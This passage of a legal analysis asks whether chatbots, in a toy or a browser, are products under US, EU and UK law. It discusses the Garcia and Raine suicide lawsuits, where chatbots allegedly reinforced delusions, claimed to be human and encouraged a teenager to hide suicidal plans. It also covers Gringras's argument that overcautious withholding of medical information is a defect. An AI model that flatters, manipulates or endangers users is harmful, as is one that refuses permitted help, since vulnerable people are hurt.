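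The second exclusion means that the Commission will act if the panda's battery burns a child, but not if a child becomes distressed after confiding in the panda for months. If a child follows the panda's directions to the knife drawer and is cut, the injury is physical, but Feldman's exclusion seems to cover it too, unless talking counts as part of the panda's "operation".

Feldman's position can be challenged. Congress defined "risk of injury" as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness", which doesn't require the product's physical characteristics to be the cause. Under the Commission's own regulations, faulty instructions or warnings can make a product defective, so the agency already treats some words as part of a product. If a printed leaflet telling children where to find knives could make the panda defective, it would be odd to exclude the same words when the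 panda speaks them.

Feldman added that the Commission's data contained no evidence of injuries from AI in toys. This is weak evidence of safety, because a hospital's injury record would be unlikely to mention what a toy had said beforehand. He also reminded manufacturers that they must report any harm they learn about.

Even a more willing Commission would find it easier to act against the toy than against the model. In many of these toys, the plush body holds a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection, while the model runs on a distant server. It is unclear whether such a model is a "component part" of the panda. The Commission could avoid that question by ordering the toy maker or importer to withdraw the panda, but the company that trained the model could keep supplying the model to everyone else.

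Some officials have therefore turned to other laws. The senators who wrote in March urged the FTC to act against unfair or deceptive marketing of AI toys. In February, Maryland legislators proposed an AI toy bill with safety assessments before sale, mandatory recalls and a ban on emotionally manipulative content. The bill would give a regulator several of the tools the attorneys general wanted, but it covers only devices that companies market to children or that children mainly use, so it would not cover the browser version.

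### Mushrooms and compasses

In the United States, claims for injuries caused by products fall mostly under state law, much of it made by judges case by case. The American Law Institute's influential summary of that law defines a product as "tangible personal property", but also includes other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way to such property. A chatbot company can argue that it provides a service, which the summary excludes.

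An older rule about books also makes it harder to classify a chatbot as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court accepted that a book is a physical object, but held that the ideas in it are not a product. The judges wrote that product liability law is "geared to the tangible world", and they feared that applying it to ideas would discourage people from writing and publishing.

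The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass, because pilots use it as a technical tool. They suggested that software might also count as a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

Under Winter, putting a model's words inside a toy panda does not make them a product, any more than showing them in a browser does. The publisher in that case won even though it had sold a physical book. If a child chokes on the panda's loose eye, the claim concerns the toy, but if a child acts on the panda's list of places to find knives, the case looks more like Winter, which was about a mushroom book.

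The compass comparison fits a chatbot's behavioural design better than its individual statements. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom because of one false sentence from a chatbot is in much the same position as the readers in Winter. But someone who complains that a chatbot endorses whatever its users believe is describing a fault in how the machine works, like a compass needle that swings towards wherever the walker hopes to go. A federal judge made a similar distinction in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), allowing product claims about an app's design to proceed.

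The judges' remark about software is of limited help. OpenAI didn't intend its April 2025 update to flatter people so much, so the software arguably failed to produce the result it was designed for, but a companion chatbot that encourages attachment may be working as designed.

### The European Union

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024. It defines a product as "any item, whether or not interconnected to other items", that a business supplies to consumers, with or without payment and even as part of a service. The EU has separate safety legislation for toys, and the general regulation covers risks that legislation doesn't. The toy panda is therefore covered, but lawyers disagree about whether standalone software is.

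Those who would count a chatbot as a product point out that an "item" need not be physical. They also note that, under the regulation, companies assessing a product's safety should consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", which sounds like a description of AI.

Their opponents can reply that a physical product may have such functions too, as the panda does. Manufacturers must also put a type, batch or serial number on each product, or on its packaging or accompanying documents if that isn't possible. This rule fits a stuffed toy better than a web page. In the preamble to the AI Act, EU legislators described the product-safety regulation as a "safety net" for lower-risk AI systems "related to products", which also fits the panda better. And when they wanted the liability directive to cover software, a year after the product-safety regulation, they named software explicitly.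 The narrower reading seems somewhat stronger, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The new Product Liability Directive leaves much less room for argument. It lists software as a product, and the preamble explains that this includes software stored on a device or used through the cloud. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* notes that the definition also covers AI and software updates. Both versions of the model are therefore products.

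The directive also treats the online model as a component of the toy if the panda cannot hold a conversation without it. An injured child's family could in principle sue both the toy maker and the model's developer, whereas a safety regulator that took action only over the toy would impose nothing on the developer.

The directive applies only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor still governs earlier products. It covers "all movables" and electricity, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that includes software. The older directive should matter less as companies replace their models. But if a developer released a model in November 2026 and only adjusted it in January, a court would have to decide whether the adjustment created a new product.

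Europe has a case similar to the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

The new directive keeps that distinction. Its preamble states that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. If a chatbot gave the horseradish advice, its developer might argue that the reply was only information. The injured user could answer that no author wrote the reply and that the software malfunctioned by producing it. The user has the better argument, particularly if the chatbot gives similar advice repeatedly, but the directive does not address the point directly.

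### The United Kingdom

British law distinguishes most sharply between a chatbot in a toy and one in a browser. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make new product-safety rules, but defines a product as a "tangible item". Ministers could therefore regulate the toy panda, and presumably the software that makes it work, but not the browser version. Parliament chose this definition more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so it would be hard to argue that chatbots had been overlooked. But the EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies in Northern Ireland, so the dispute over the word "item" in that regulation matters there too.

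People who want compensation use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "any goods or electricity". The law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as applying to physical products. In St Albans v International Computers (1996), one appeal judge thought that, in sale-of-goods law, a disk carrying a program was goods but the program alone was not. Applied to the 1987 Act, his view would make the panda a product but not the browser version, even if both gave the same reply.

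The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, wants to remove that distinction. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included the question of whether the 1987 definition should cover software. Its *Product liability* consultation (October 2026) provisionally proposed that the definition should cover software and AI systems "embedded in a physical medium or supplied digitally". The proposed definition of "supply" would include downloads and other digital delivery.

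The Commission would also include the "design components and features" of social media and other online platforms. That could let a claimant challenge one feature without showing that the whole platform was defective. A chatbot's memory or persona might not qualify as such a feature if the chatbot doesn't count as a platform, but either would still be covered as part of an AI system.

None of this is law yet. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to send its recommendations to Parliament late that year. The recommendations would concern liability, so ministers could not use the 2025 Act to make safety rules for the browser version unless Parliament also changed that Act.

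### Bills that declare chatbots to be products

Legislators can avoid arguments about whether a chatbot is an "article" or an "item" by declaring that it is a product. Three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, published a model law that does this in January 2026. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) reports that more than 70 organisations endorsed the approach.

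The June version of the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) states that "Chatbots are products for the purposes of product liability actions." It defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates information in a way that "simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation", which covers both the panda and the browser version. A provider is anyone who creates a chatbot, distributes it or otherwise makes it available, which includes the model's developer, the toy maker and probably a shop that sells the panda.

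The model bill would hold chatbot providers to a stricter standard than the makers of other products. The maker of an electric heater can be liable without having been careless, but only if the heater is defective. The bill would make providers liable for any injury their chatbots cause to users, however careful the providers had been, and its liability section never mentions a defect. Suppose the browser version correctly tells a user that her illness is incurable, and she collapses from the shock. The chatbot has no defect, but on a literal reading of the bill the company could be liable. A court might still require a defect because the bill refers to product liability actions, but it would be safer for the drafters to write that requirement in.

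New Jersey's A5607 is based on the model bill. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the New Jersey bill would also make providers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. It covers customer-service and productivity chatbots as well as companions, and applies to businesses that offer a chatbot as well as those that build one. A bank could therefore be liable for what the chatbot on its website did. The bill was introduced on 5 October 2026 and cleared an Assembly committee 5–1–1 two weeks later. In mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee, and it still needed to pass the full Assembly and the Senate and get the governor's signature.

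A similar bill in Illinois, HB5044, contains only the liability provisions. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, opposed it, calling the classification of AI systems as products the bill's "core error" and arguing that fraud and negligence laws already dealt with bad actors. Negligence law does provide a remedy, but a claimant must show that the company was careless, and the company is likely to hold most of the evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* page shows that the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee in March 2026, although EPIC (2026) was still testifying in its favour in May.

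Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the more conventional *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress. It defines an AI system as a product whether it operates alone or inside other hardware. A claimant would have to prove that the developer was careless, broke an express promise about the product or supplied a defective one, so the company whose chatbot gave the bad medical news would have a much better defence.

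The senators' definition of "design" is especially useful for regulating chatbot behaviour because it includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer could not argue that sycophancy was outside the design because nobody intended it. Their definition of an AI system is looser. It includes any software that uses statistical models to make predictions or recommendations, so an ordinary weather app would qualify.

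Under the bill, the developer of the panda's model would usually be liable, while the toy maker would be liable if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. An injured family could sue the toy maker instead if the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts. This would help when an American toy company used a foreign developer's model.

The AI LEAD Act has made little visible progress. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026, eleven months after the senators proposed it. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, supporters will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is leaving the Senate.

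Several of these bills would let officials sue for court orders against chatbot companies, and the model bill would require companies to publish risk assessments every quarter. But neither the state bills nor the AI LEAD Act would change the word "article" in the Consumer Product Safety Act. A company could therefore be liable for a defective chatbot that runs in a browser and still have no duty to report the defect to the CPSC.

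## When is a way of conversing a defect?

Once a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the injured person still has to show that it was defective. US lawyers recognise three kinds of defect. A design defect lies in the maker's plans. A manufacturing defect is a departure from those plans, such as a badly soldered joint in one heater. A warning defect is a lack of instructions or warnings that would have made the product reasonably safe.

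Manufacturing defects are the easiest to prove, because the claimant need only show that one unit differs from the plans, however careful the maker was. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), written for lawyers who represent injured people, proposes treating harmful mental-health advice as a design defect if the model worked as intended and a manufacturing defect if it malfunctioned. The proposal about malfunctions is doubtful, because everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot talks to the same model, so no single unit can differ from the rest. A claimant could instead compare the chatbot's replies with the company's published rules, but then every reply that broke a rule would be a defect. OpenAI's improved GPT-5 still broke the company's rules in 8 per cent of its difficult test conversations, and whether a company should have accepted that failure rate is a question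 about design.

Advocate Magazine also complains that ChatGPT opens with an empty box and no warning. But a warning may do little, because participants in Cheng's experiments were swayed just as much when they knew that a reply came from an AI. US courts also don't generally let a company rely on a warning when it could reasonably have made the product safer, so most of the argument is about design.

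### Expectations, risks and alternatives

American courts use two main tests to judge designs. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A heater that sets fire to curtains would fail. An ordinary user's expectations of a chatbot are harder to establish, and they change. If everyone comes to know that chatbots flatter people, a company could argue that users now expect flattery, so the test could become easier to pass as the fault becomes better known.

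Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs a design's dangers against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. In many states the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version of the product.

| Law | What the court decides | Must the claimant identify a safer design? |
|---|---|---|
| States that follow the American Law Institute's 1998 summary | Whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks | Usually |
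| California | Whether the product fell short of ordinary expectations, or its risks outweigh its benefits | No; once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must justify the design |
| Florida | Mainly whether the product fell short of ordinary expectations | No, though it may help |
| EU directive of 2024 | Whether the product provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires | No |
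| UK Act of 1987 | Whether the product is as safe as people generally are entitled to expect | No |

Advocate Magazine cites Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot whose users did better than people on a waiting list, as evidence that safer alternatives exist. But Therabot needs clinicians to supervise it, and it doesn't help people write code or plan holidays. Cars are safer than motorcycles, but that doesn't make motorcycles defective. A safer version of the same general-purpose chatbot would be a more convincing alternative.

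A company's later model shows that an improvement was possible, but US federal courts don't allow claimants to use later safety improvements to prove that the earlier design was defective. They may admit them to show feasibility if the company disputes it. California's courts are more permissive in strict-liability cases, which don't require proof of carelessness. Under the EU directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one later appears. Without these limits, companies might hesitate to improve a chatbot for fear of creating evidence that the old version was defective.

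### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A chatbot has 100 million weekly users. Each week, serious delusion reinforcement affects 2 in every 100,000 users with the old version and 5 in every 100,000 with the new one, so the number of people affected rises from 2,000 to 5,000. Users rate the new version 4.32 out of 5 and the old one 4.27.

The old version is an obvious alternative design, because the company has already built it and run it at full scale. Going back to it would spare 3,000 people a week and lower satisfaction by 0.05 points. Some of that satisfaction may come from the flattery that causes the harm, so a court should hesitate to count all of it as a benefit. If even one in 100 of the additional cases led to a hospital admission, the new version would cause 30 admissions a week. On these facts, a claimant would have a strong case that the new version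 is defective.

Suppose, though, that the new version is also better at spotting medical emergencies and gets 60 more people a week to hospital in time. Going back to the old version would do more harm than good. The claimant would have to show that the company could have kept the medical improvement without the reinforcement, which is much harder to prove from outside the company. Most disputes are likely to be of this kind, because companies change many things in one update.

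The additional 3,000 people each week might be the same people every time or a new group, so the total over a year could be anywhere from 3,000 to 156,000.

Even a clear difference between the versions may not settle an individual claim. If the update caused the whole increase, three in five of the people affected under the new version would have avoided reinforcement under the old one. For any one person affected, there is then a 60 per cent chance that the update caused the reinforcement, which is enough to meet a civil court's usual standard of more likely than not. They would still have to prove that the reinforcement made them ill. If the rate had risen only from 2 to 3, the chance would be one in three, and nobody could win on the statistics alone. The update would still affect 1,000 more people a week, so a regulator concerned with the total could still act.

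The company would also have to notice the increase. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 5 per 100,000, it would need to compare about 610,000 users of each version. A laboratory test with a few thousand conversations would almost certainly miss it.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

European and British courts ask what safety people are entitled to expect, which may be more or less than they actually expect. A company therefore can't lower the standard by making its product's faults well known. Under the EU directive, courts consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can keep learning after release, and what its intended users need. A companion chatbot sold to lonely people might have to be safer for them than a coding assistant would have to be.

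The British wording leaves more open. Under section 3 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, as Legal 500 describes it, the test is the safety that "persons generally" are entitled to expect. In A v National Blood Authority (2001), a judge held that patients were entitled to expect uninfected blood, and refused to consider whether the suppliers could have avoided the infection. In Wilkes v DePuy (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, another judge thought that a product's benefits and the practicality of a safer design could matter. A chatbot company would prefer Wilkes, because it could point to the people its product helps.

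A defect is also hard to prove because the company holds the training records and test results. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* notes that the new EU rules include rebuttable presumptions, which a court accepts in the claimant's favour until the company disproves them. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use.

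In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving it. In the worked example, an injured user could ask for the company's weekly counts. If the company refused to comply with a disclosure order, the court would presume a defect. If the company complied, the user would have the figures of 2 and 5.

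Proving that the defect caused the injury may still be difficult. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. An electrical fault typically causes burns, but researchers don't yet know whether reinforcing delusions typically causes psychosis in people who were previously well.

The Law Commission has provisionally proposed a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect in the UK. It would also add a rebuttable presumption of defect and a mechanism for sharing risk in cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". The word "exceptional" suggests that judges would use the presumption sparingly, but claims about AI may often qualify because the Commission's terms of reference raised the opacity, autonomy and latency of AI systems as obstacles for claimants, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

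The Commission would keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. One of them protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be difficult to use for sycophancy, which AI researchers had described in detail by 2023.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether to dismiss her claims before hearing any evidence. Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the judge's order recounts them without deciding whether they are.

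Garcia alleged that Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also to others, including a supposed "licensed CBT therapist". He fell in love with one of the *Game of Thrones* characters, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A real therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 Sewell told the character that he would "come home" to it, and its replies urged him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

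The lawsuit identified several design features as defects:

- Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and displayed the moving dots that suggest someone is typing.
- Many insisted that they were real people.
- The company did not verify ages or filter content adequately, and until August 2024 app stores rated the app as suitable for children of 12.
- Characters that users created still depended mainly on the company's programming and training, so the company could not easily blame the users.

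In testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Character.AI's developer argued that its chatbot was software and not a good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims arising from "defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" within it. She reasoned that only the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

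The distinction between an app's features and its expression is hard to apply to behavioural design. A missing age check is plainly a feature, and the sentence urging Sewell to come home looks like expression, but a habit of stuttering or of claiming to be human is a design choice that reaches the user only as words. Judge Conway accepted the characters' human-like nature as an alleged defect when she considered Google's role, which suggests that a general manner of conversing can qualify as a defect even if a particular sentence cannot.

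The judge also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and helped to integrate its models into the app. That could matter to other families if the app's developer cannot pay. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that the judge dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She left the free-speech defence open.

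The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Peart and colleagues note that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits that several families had brought over teenagers' suicides. The ruling still gives other claimants an argument for surviving a motion to dismiss, but it doesn't bind other courts. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this may offer "false hope".

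### Raine and the later suits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. Under the consumer-expectation test, they argued that no reasonable consumer would expect an AI to cultivate intimacy with a child or give him instructions for suicide.

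According to Advocate Magazine's account of the complaint, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework help and was soon spending four hours a day on it. The complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to hide his plans from his family and gave him technical guidance. His parents say OpenAI's systems tracked 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but the company's moderation tool gave his last photograph a score of zero for self-harm risk.

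These allegations point to two different faults. The detector failed if the photograph scored zero, but if the system had counted hundreds of mentions of suicide, detection worked and didn't lead to an effective response. The alternative design would be a better detector for the photograph and, for the messages, a stronger response such as ending the conversation or contacting a parent. The total of 1,275 is less informative than it looks, because it presumably includes the times when ChatGPT urged Adam to get help.

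OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. These are also one side's assertions.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that month. Four concerned suicides, and three concerned people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. One of the three, Allan Brooks, had spent about three weeks believing he had made a world-changing discovery in mathematics. The claimants alleged OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into one week before releasing GPT-4o.

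In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleged that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was conspiring against him. She wasn't the user, so the companies can't argue that she ignored a warning or broke the terms of use, just as a heater maker can't blame misuse on a neighbour whose house catches fire.

None of the suits against OpenAI appears to have produced a verdict.

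### Fitting the tests to conversation

Sewell's case shows how hard it can be to classify a warm reply. In an earlier conversation that his mother quoted, he told the character he would keep living so they could be together. The attachment she blames for his death may have given him a reason to stay alive that day. A court would miss any such benefit if it looked only at the final messages, and would miss the harm if it looked at average satisfaction.

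Chatbots also answer the same message differently on different occasions, so a single harmful reply is not enough to establish whether the model produces such replies once in ten conversations or once in a million. An expert could replay the user's conversation hundreds of times on the version the user had, with the same memory, and then on the proposed alternative. If the first produced harmful replies in 80 of 1,000 attempts and the second in 10, the court would have good evidence of a difference in design. This works only if the company has kept the old model and the user's stored profile.

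In Boston Scientific (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators had an abnormally high risk of failure, a court could treat every device in the group as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. A claimant could argue by analogy that a model with an abnormal tendency to reinforce delusions is defective for everyone who uses it. The analogy is imperfect because the Court justified its high safety standard on the ground that patients depend on pacemakers to stay alive.

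Abnormal behaviour is harder to define. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots replied inappropriately to at least 20 per cent of short mental-health scenarios on average, while human therapists did so in 7 per cent. Nobody has established that 7 per cent is the legal limit, or that a general chatbot should match a therapist. In another study they cite, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96 per cent of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but only 52 per cent of implicit ones. A court could therefore find the same model safe or unsafe depending on how the testers phrased the messages.

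Experts may also disagree about how to rate a chatbot's replies. Three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies often disagreed, because some gave priority to safety and others to engagement or cultural context. A benchmark can show that one version is worse than another, but a court or legislature still has to decide how much risk is too much.

One response is to examine the company's conduct as well as the model's. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that the traditional tests suit products with fixed conditions but not products that behave. She proposes a new category, "risk management defects". Under this approach, a court might give less weight to one strange reply than to whether the company tested for delusion reinforcement, monitored it after release and acted on the results. The allegation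 about the single week of testing would then be central. However, a company with thorough records might escape liability for a dangerous chatbot, even though product liability exists partly to compensate people injured by the products of careful companies.

### The user's own act

Even if a chatbot is defective, the company may argue that the user's own decision caused the harm. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between a defendant's wrong and the death. They have made exceptions, for example where the defendant had taken responsibility for the person's care or had produced the mental state that led to the suicide. The families' lawyers will argue that a chatbot that reinforced someone's despair for months falls within the second exception. They will have to prove the chatbot's effect on that person's mind, where the scientific evidence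 is weakest.

OpenAI's argument about misuse depends partly on whether the company should have foreseen that misuse. Manufacturers must generally allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is quite foreseeable that a teenager would evade a safeguard by saying he is writing a story. OpenAI published its weekly estimate of suicidal conversations only after Adam's death, but the figure will make it hard for the company to call such conversations unexpected in later cases.

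The EU directive lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. But the company can't reduce its liability to the victim merely because a third person's act also contributed. In an EU case like that of Suzanne Adams, her son's part in her death would not reduce the company's liability, provided that her estate had proved that the product was defective and that the defect helped cause her death.

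### Withholding help as a defect

Companies that fear lawsuits may train chatbots to refuse difficult conversations. People could then lose useful help, and some have few other sources of it. In the Mental Health UK survey that Peart and colleagues cite, 24 per cent of those who used chatbots for support said long waits for other help were one reason.

In *Defensive AI*, Gringras argues that excessive caution can make a chatbot defective. He imagines a patient who tells a chatbot that she has persistent headaches, failing peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot talks about eye strain and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, it warns of a possible pituitary tumour and recommends an urgent scan. Gringras says his own study of six leading models found this pattern of withholding information from laypeople.

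He thinks a defect would be unusually easy to prove because the company already supplies the alternative design to physicians. The patient might also rely on the negligence rule that anyone who volunteers to help must do so with reasonable care. She had no false sense of safety before she asked, but a reassuring half-answer may have persuaded her not to see a doctor. In some states, she would need to prove only that the company increased her risk of harm. In one Washington case, the court allowed a claim for lost chance after a late diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent.

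This is a good reason to count omissions in the risk-utility test, but the alternative design is less straightforward than Gringras suggests. A chatbot usually can't verify that someone is a physician. Advocate Magazine criticises chatbots for giving dangerous information about self-harm to people who present a request as research or fiction. In both cases, the user gets a fuller answer by making an unverified claim. The company could treat users alike by giving everyone the fuller answer about the tumour, but it should give nobody the details of suicide methods.

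Gringras also believes that companies withhold medical information to reduce their legal risk. His comparison of answers can't establish that motive, since a company might also worry about frightening people or giving a wrong diagnosis. If he is right, the threat of claims for omissions might offset the threat of claims for harmful advice, but probably only partly. This is because a patient whose tumour is discovered a year late may never connect the delay with a chatbot's vague answer, whereas a family that finds a disturbing transcript knows whom to blame.

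A regulator could correct for this by measuring both kinds of failure. In the worked example, the company could cut delusion reinforcement from 5 to 2 per 100,000, matching the old version's rate, by making its chatbot end every conversation that mentioned mental illness. But people who wanted to know whether to call a crisis line would then get no answer.

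## Does psychological harm count as injury?

A product-safety case against a chatbot must show that it has a defect and that the defect causes or threatens a kind of harm the law recognises. Legislators wrote most of the definitions of harm with burns and broken bones in mind. Lawyers call mental harm a psychiatric injury when it amounts to a medically recognised condition, such as psychosis or depression. Distress, dependence and false belief don't meet that definition.

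Suppose a man wrongly suspects that his wife is secretly recording him for his employer. He asks a chatbot, which agrees with him and helps him look for proof every night for four months. The table lists five ways this could end and shows whether each body of law would recognise the result as harm. It assumes that the law covers the chatbot and that he or his family can prove everything else.

| Outcome | US safety regulation | US injury claims | EU safety regulation | EU injury claims (2024 directive) | UK injury claims (1987 Act) |
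|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital treatment for psychosis | Disputed | Depends on the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosed depression | Disputed | Depends on the state | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence without a diagnosis | No | Rarely | Possibly | No | Probably not |
| Lost marriage or savings, without illness | No | Rarely | No | No | No |

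### "Serious or frequent illness"

"Risk of injury" in the American safety statute covers death, personal injury and "serious or frequent illness". Congress did not define personal injury or illness, or limit either to physical harm. In ordinary English, psychosis that puts someone in hospital is a serious illness. Milder depression could also count as "frequent" illness if a chatbot caused enough of it.

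The Consumer Product Safety Commission's reporting rules partly support this reading. The agency presumes that an injury is serious if it keeps someone away from school or work for more than a day, as depression often does. But its other examples include fractures, concussions and cuts that need stitches, so a company could reply that the agency meant only bodily injuries.

The Commission's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, says it has no authority over psychological harm, and he would probably not act even on the man's suicide. The agency's long focus on physical hazards supports his position, but the wording of the definition does not. Because American courts no longer defer to agencies about what a statute means, a court need not accept Feldman's narrow reading of "illness". But courts rarely force an agency to enforce its own statute, so a wider reading would matter most under a chairman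 who wanted it.

Dependence and divorce are outside the definition on either reading, because neither is a death, an injury or an illness.

### Emotional distress in American courts

American courts readily compensate emotional distress that comes with a bodily injury. Someone whose heater burns his hand can also claim for the nightmares that follow. Claims for emotional distress alone have to satisfy additional rules, which vary by state.

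Florida, where Megan Garcia's son lived, generally allows claims for emotional distress only when the distress follows from a physical impact, though its courts have made exceptions. In Hagan v. Coca-Cola (2001), two sisters drank from a bottle that seemed to contain a used condom and feared they had caught HIV. The state's Supreme Court held that people who swallow contaminated food or drink can claim for distress without proving a physical injury. That exception doesn't cover reading messages, even the thousands that the man in the example has read, so he might recover nothing even for psychosis.

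Other states ask whether the claimant was in immediate physical danger, or whether the distress produced physical symptoms. Some courts instead treat the brain as part of the body. In 2008 a Michigan appeals court accepted that a train driver's post-traumatic stress disorder could be a "bodily injury", partly because a brain scan showed abnormalities.

California is more generous, and one of its leading cases resembles the example. In Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and advised her to tell her husband. She suspected him of an affair, and the marriage broke down. California's Supreme Court allowed the husband to claim for serious emotional distress even though he had no physical injury. Later decisions limited the rule to defendants who owe the claimant a particular duty, often because of an existing relationship. A hospital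 that sends a patient to warn her husband has taken on such a duty. A chatbot company would argue that it owes no such duty to its user, let alone to his wife.

Product liability also generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. If a chatbot persuades someone to spend his savings on surveillance detectors, he would need a different claim, such as fraud or a breach of consumer-protection law.

### Psychological health in EU law

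EU legislators included mental health in the preamble of the General Product Safety Regulation. The articles require a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety but do not define health. The preamble cites the World Health Organization's definition, a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being, and says companies should consider the mental-health risks of connected products, especially for children. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. This one is probably enough to settle any doubt about psychosis and depression, which are illnesses in any case, and an authority could use it to argue that dependence counts too. An authority is unlikely to read "social well-being" so literally that it treats a divorce as a health effect.

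The new Product Liability Directive is more precise, defining damage to cover personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, a doctor must certify the damage, and it must be of a kind that affects the person's general health and could require treatment. The preamble cites the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases as a guide.

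Freshfields' *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* (2025) calls medically recognised psychological harm a standalone category of harm, so a claimant needs a recognised condition but no bodily injury. Lexology's *Product liability for psychological harm* (2026) goes too far in suggesting that claims for "psychological distress" are becoming easier in the EU, at least in the ordinary sense of "distress". The directive still does not provide compensation for distress without a medical condition, even if it lasts for months.

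The directive also produces an odd result for financial losses. If the man empties his savings account because he has become psychotic, he can claim the savings as a loss resulting from his psychological injury, but he can't claim the same loss if the chatbot merely persuades him to spend the money.

Doctors could change what counts as medically recognised damage without any change in the law. The World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases in 2019, defining it by loss of control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite harm, normally over at least 12 months. The classification also has a residual category for other addictive behaviours. A psychiatrist might already use that category for someone who cannot control their chatbot use, and a court would then have to decide whether the condition qualified as medically recognised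 damage.

### Psychiatric harm in the United Kingdom

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines personal injury to include impairment of a person's "physical or mental condition". Psychosis and diagnosed depression meet that definition. Dependence might meet it on a generous reading, but British judges have long refused compensation for grief and distress that fall short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they would probably refuse it for dependence too. For now, the question has no practical effect for most chatbot users because standalone chatbots fall outside the Act, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

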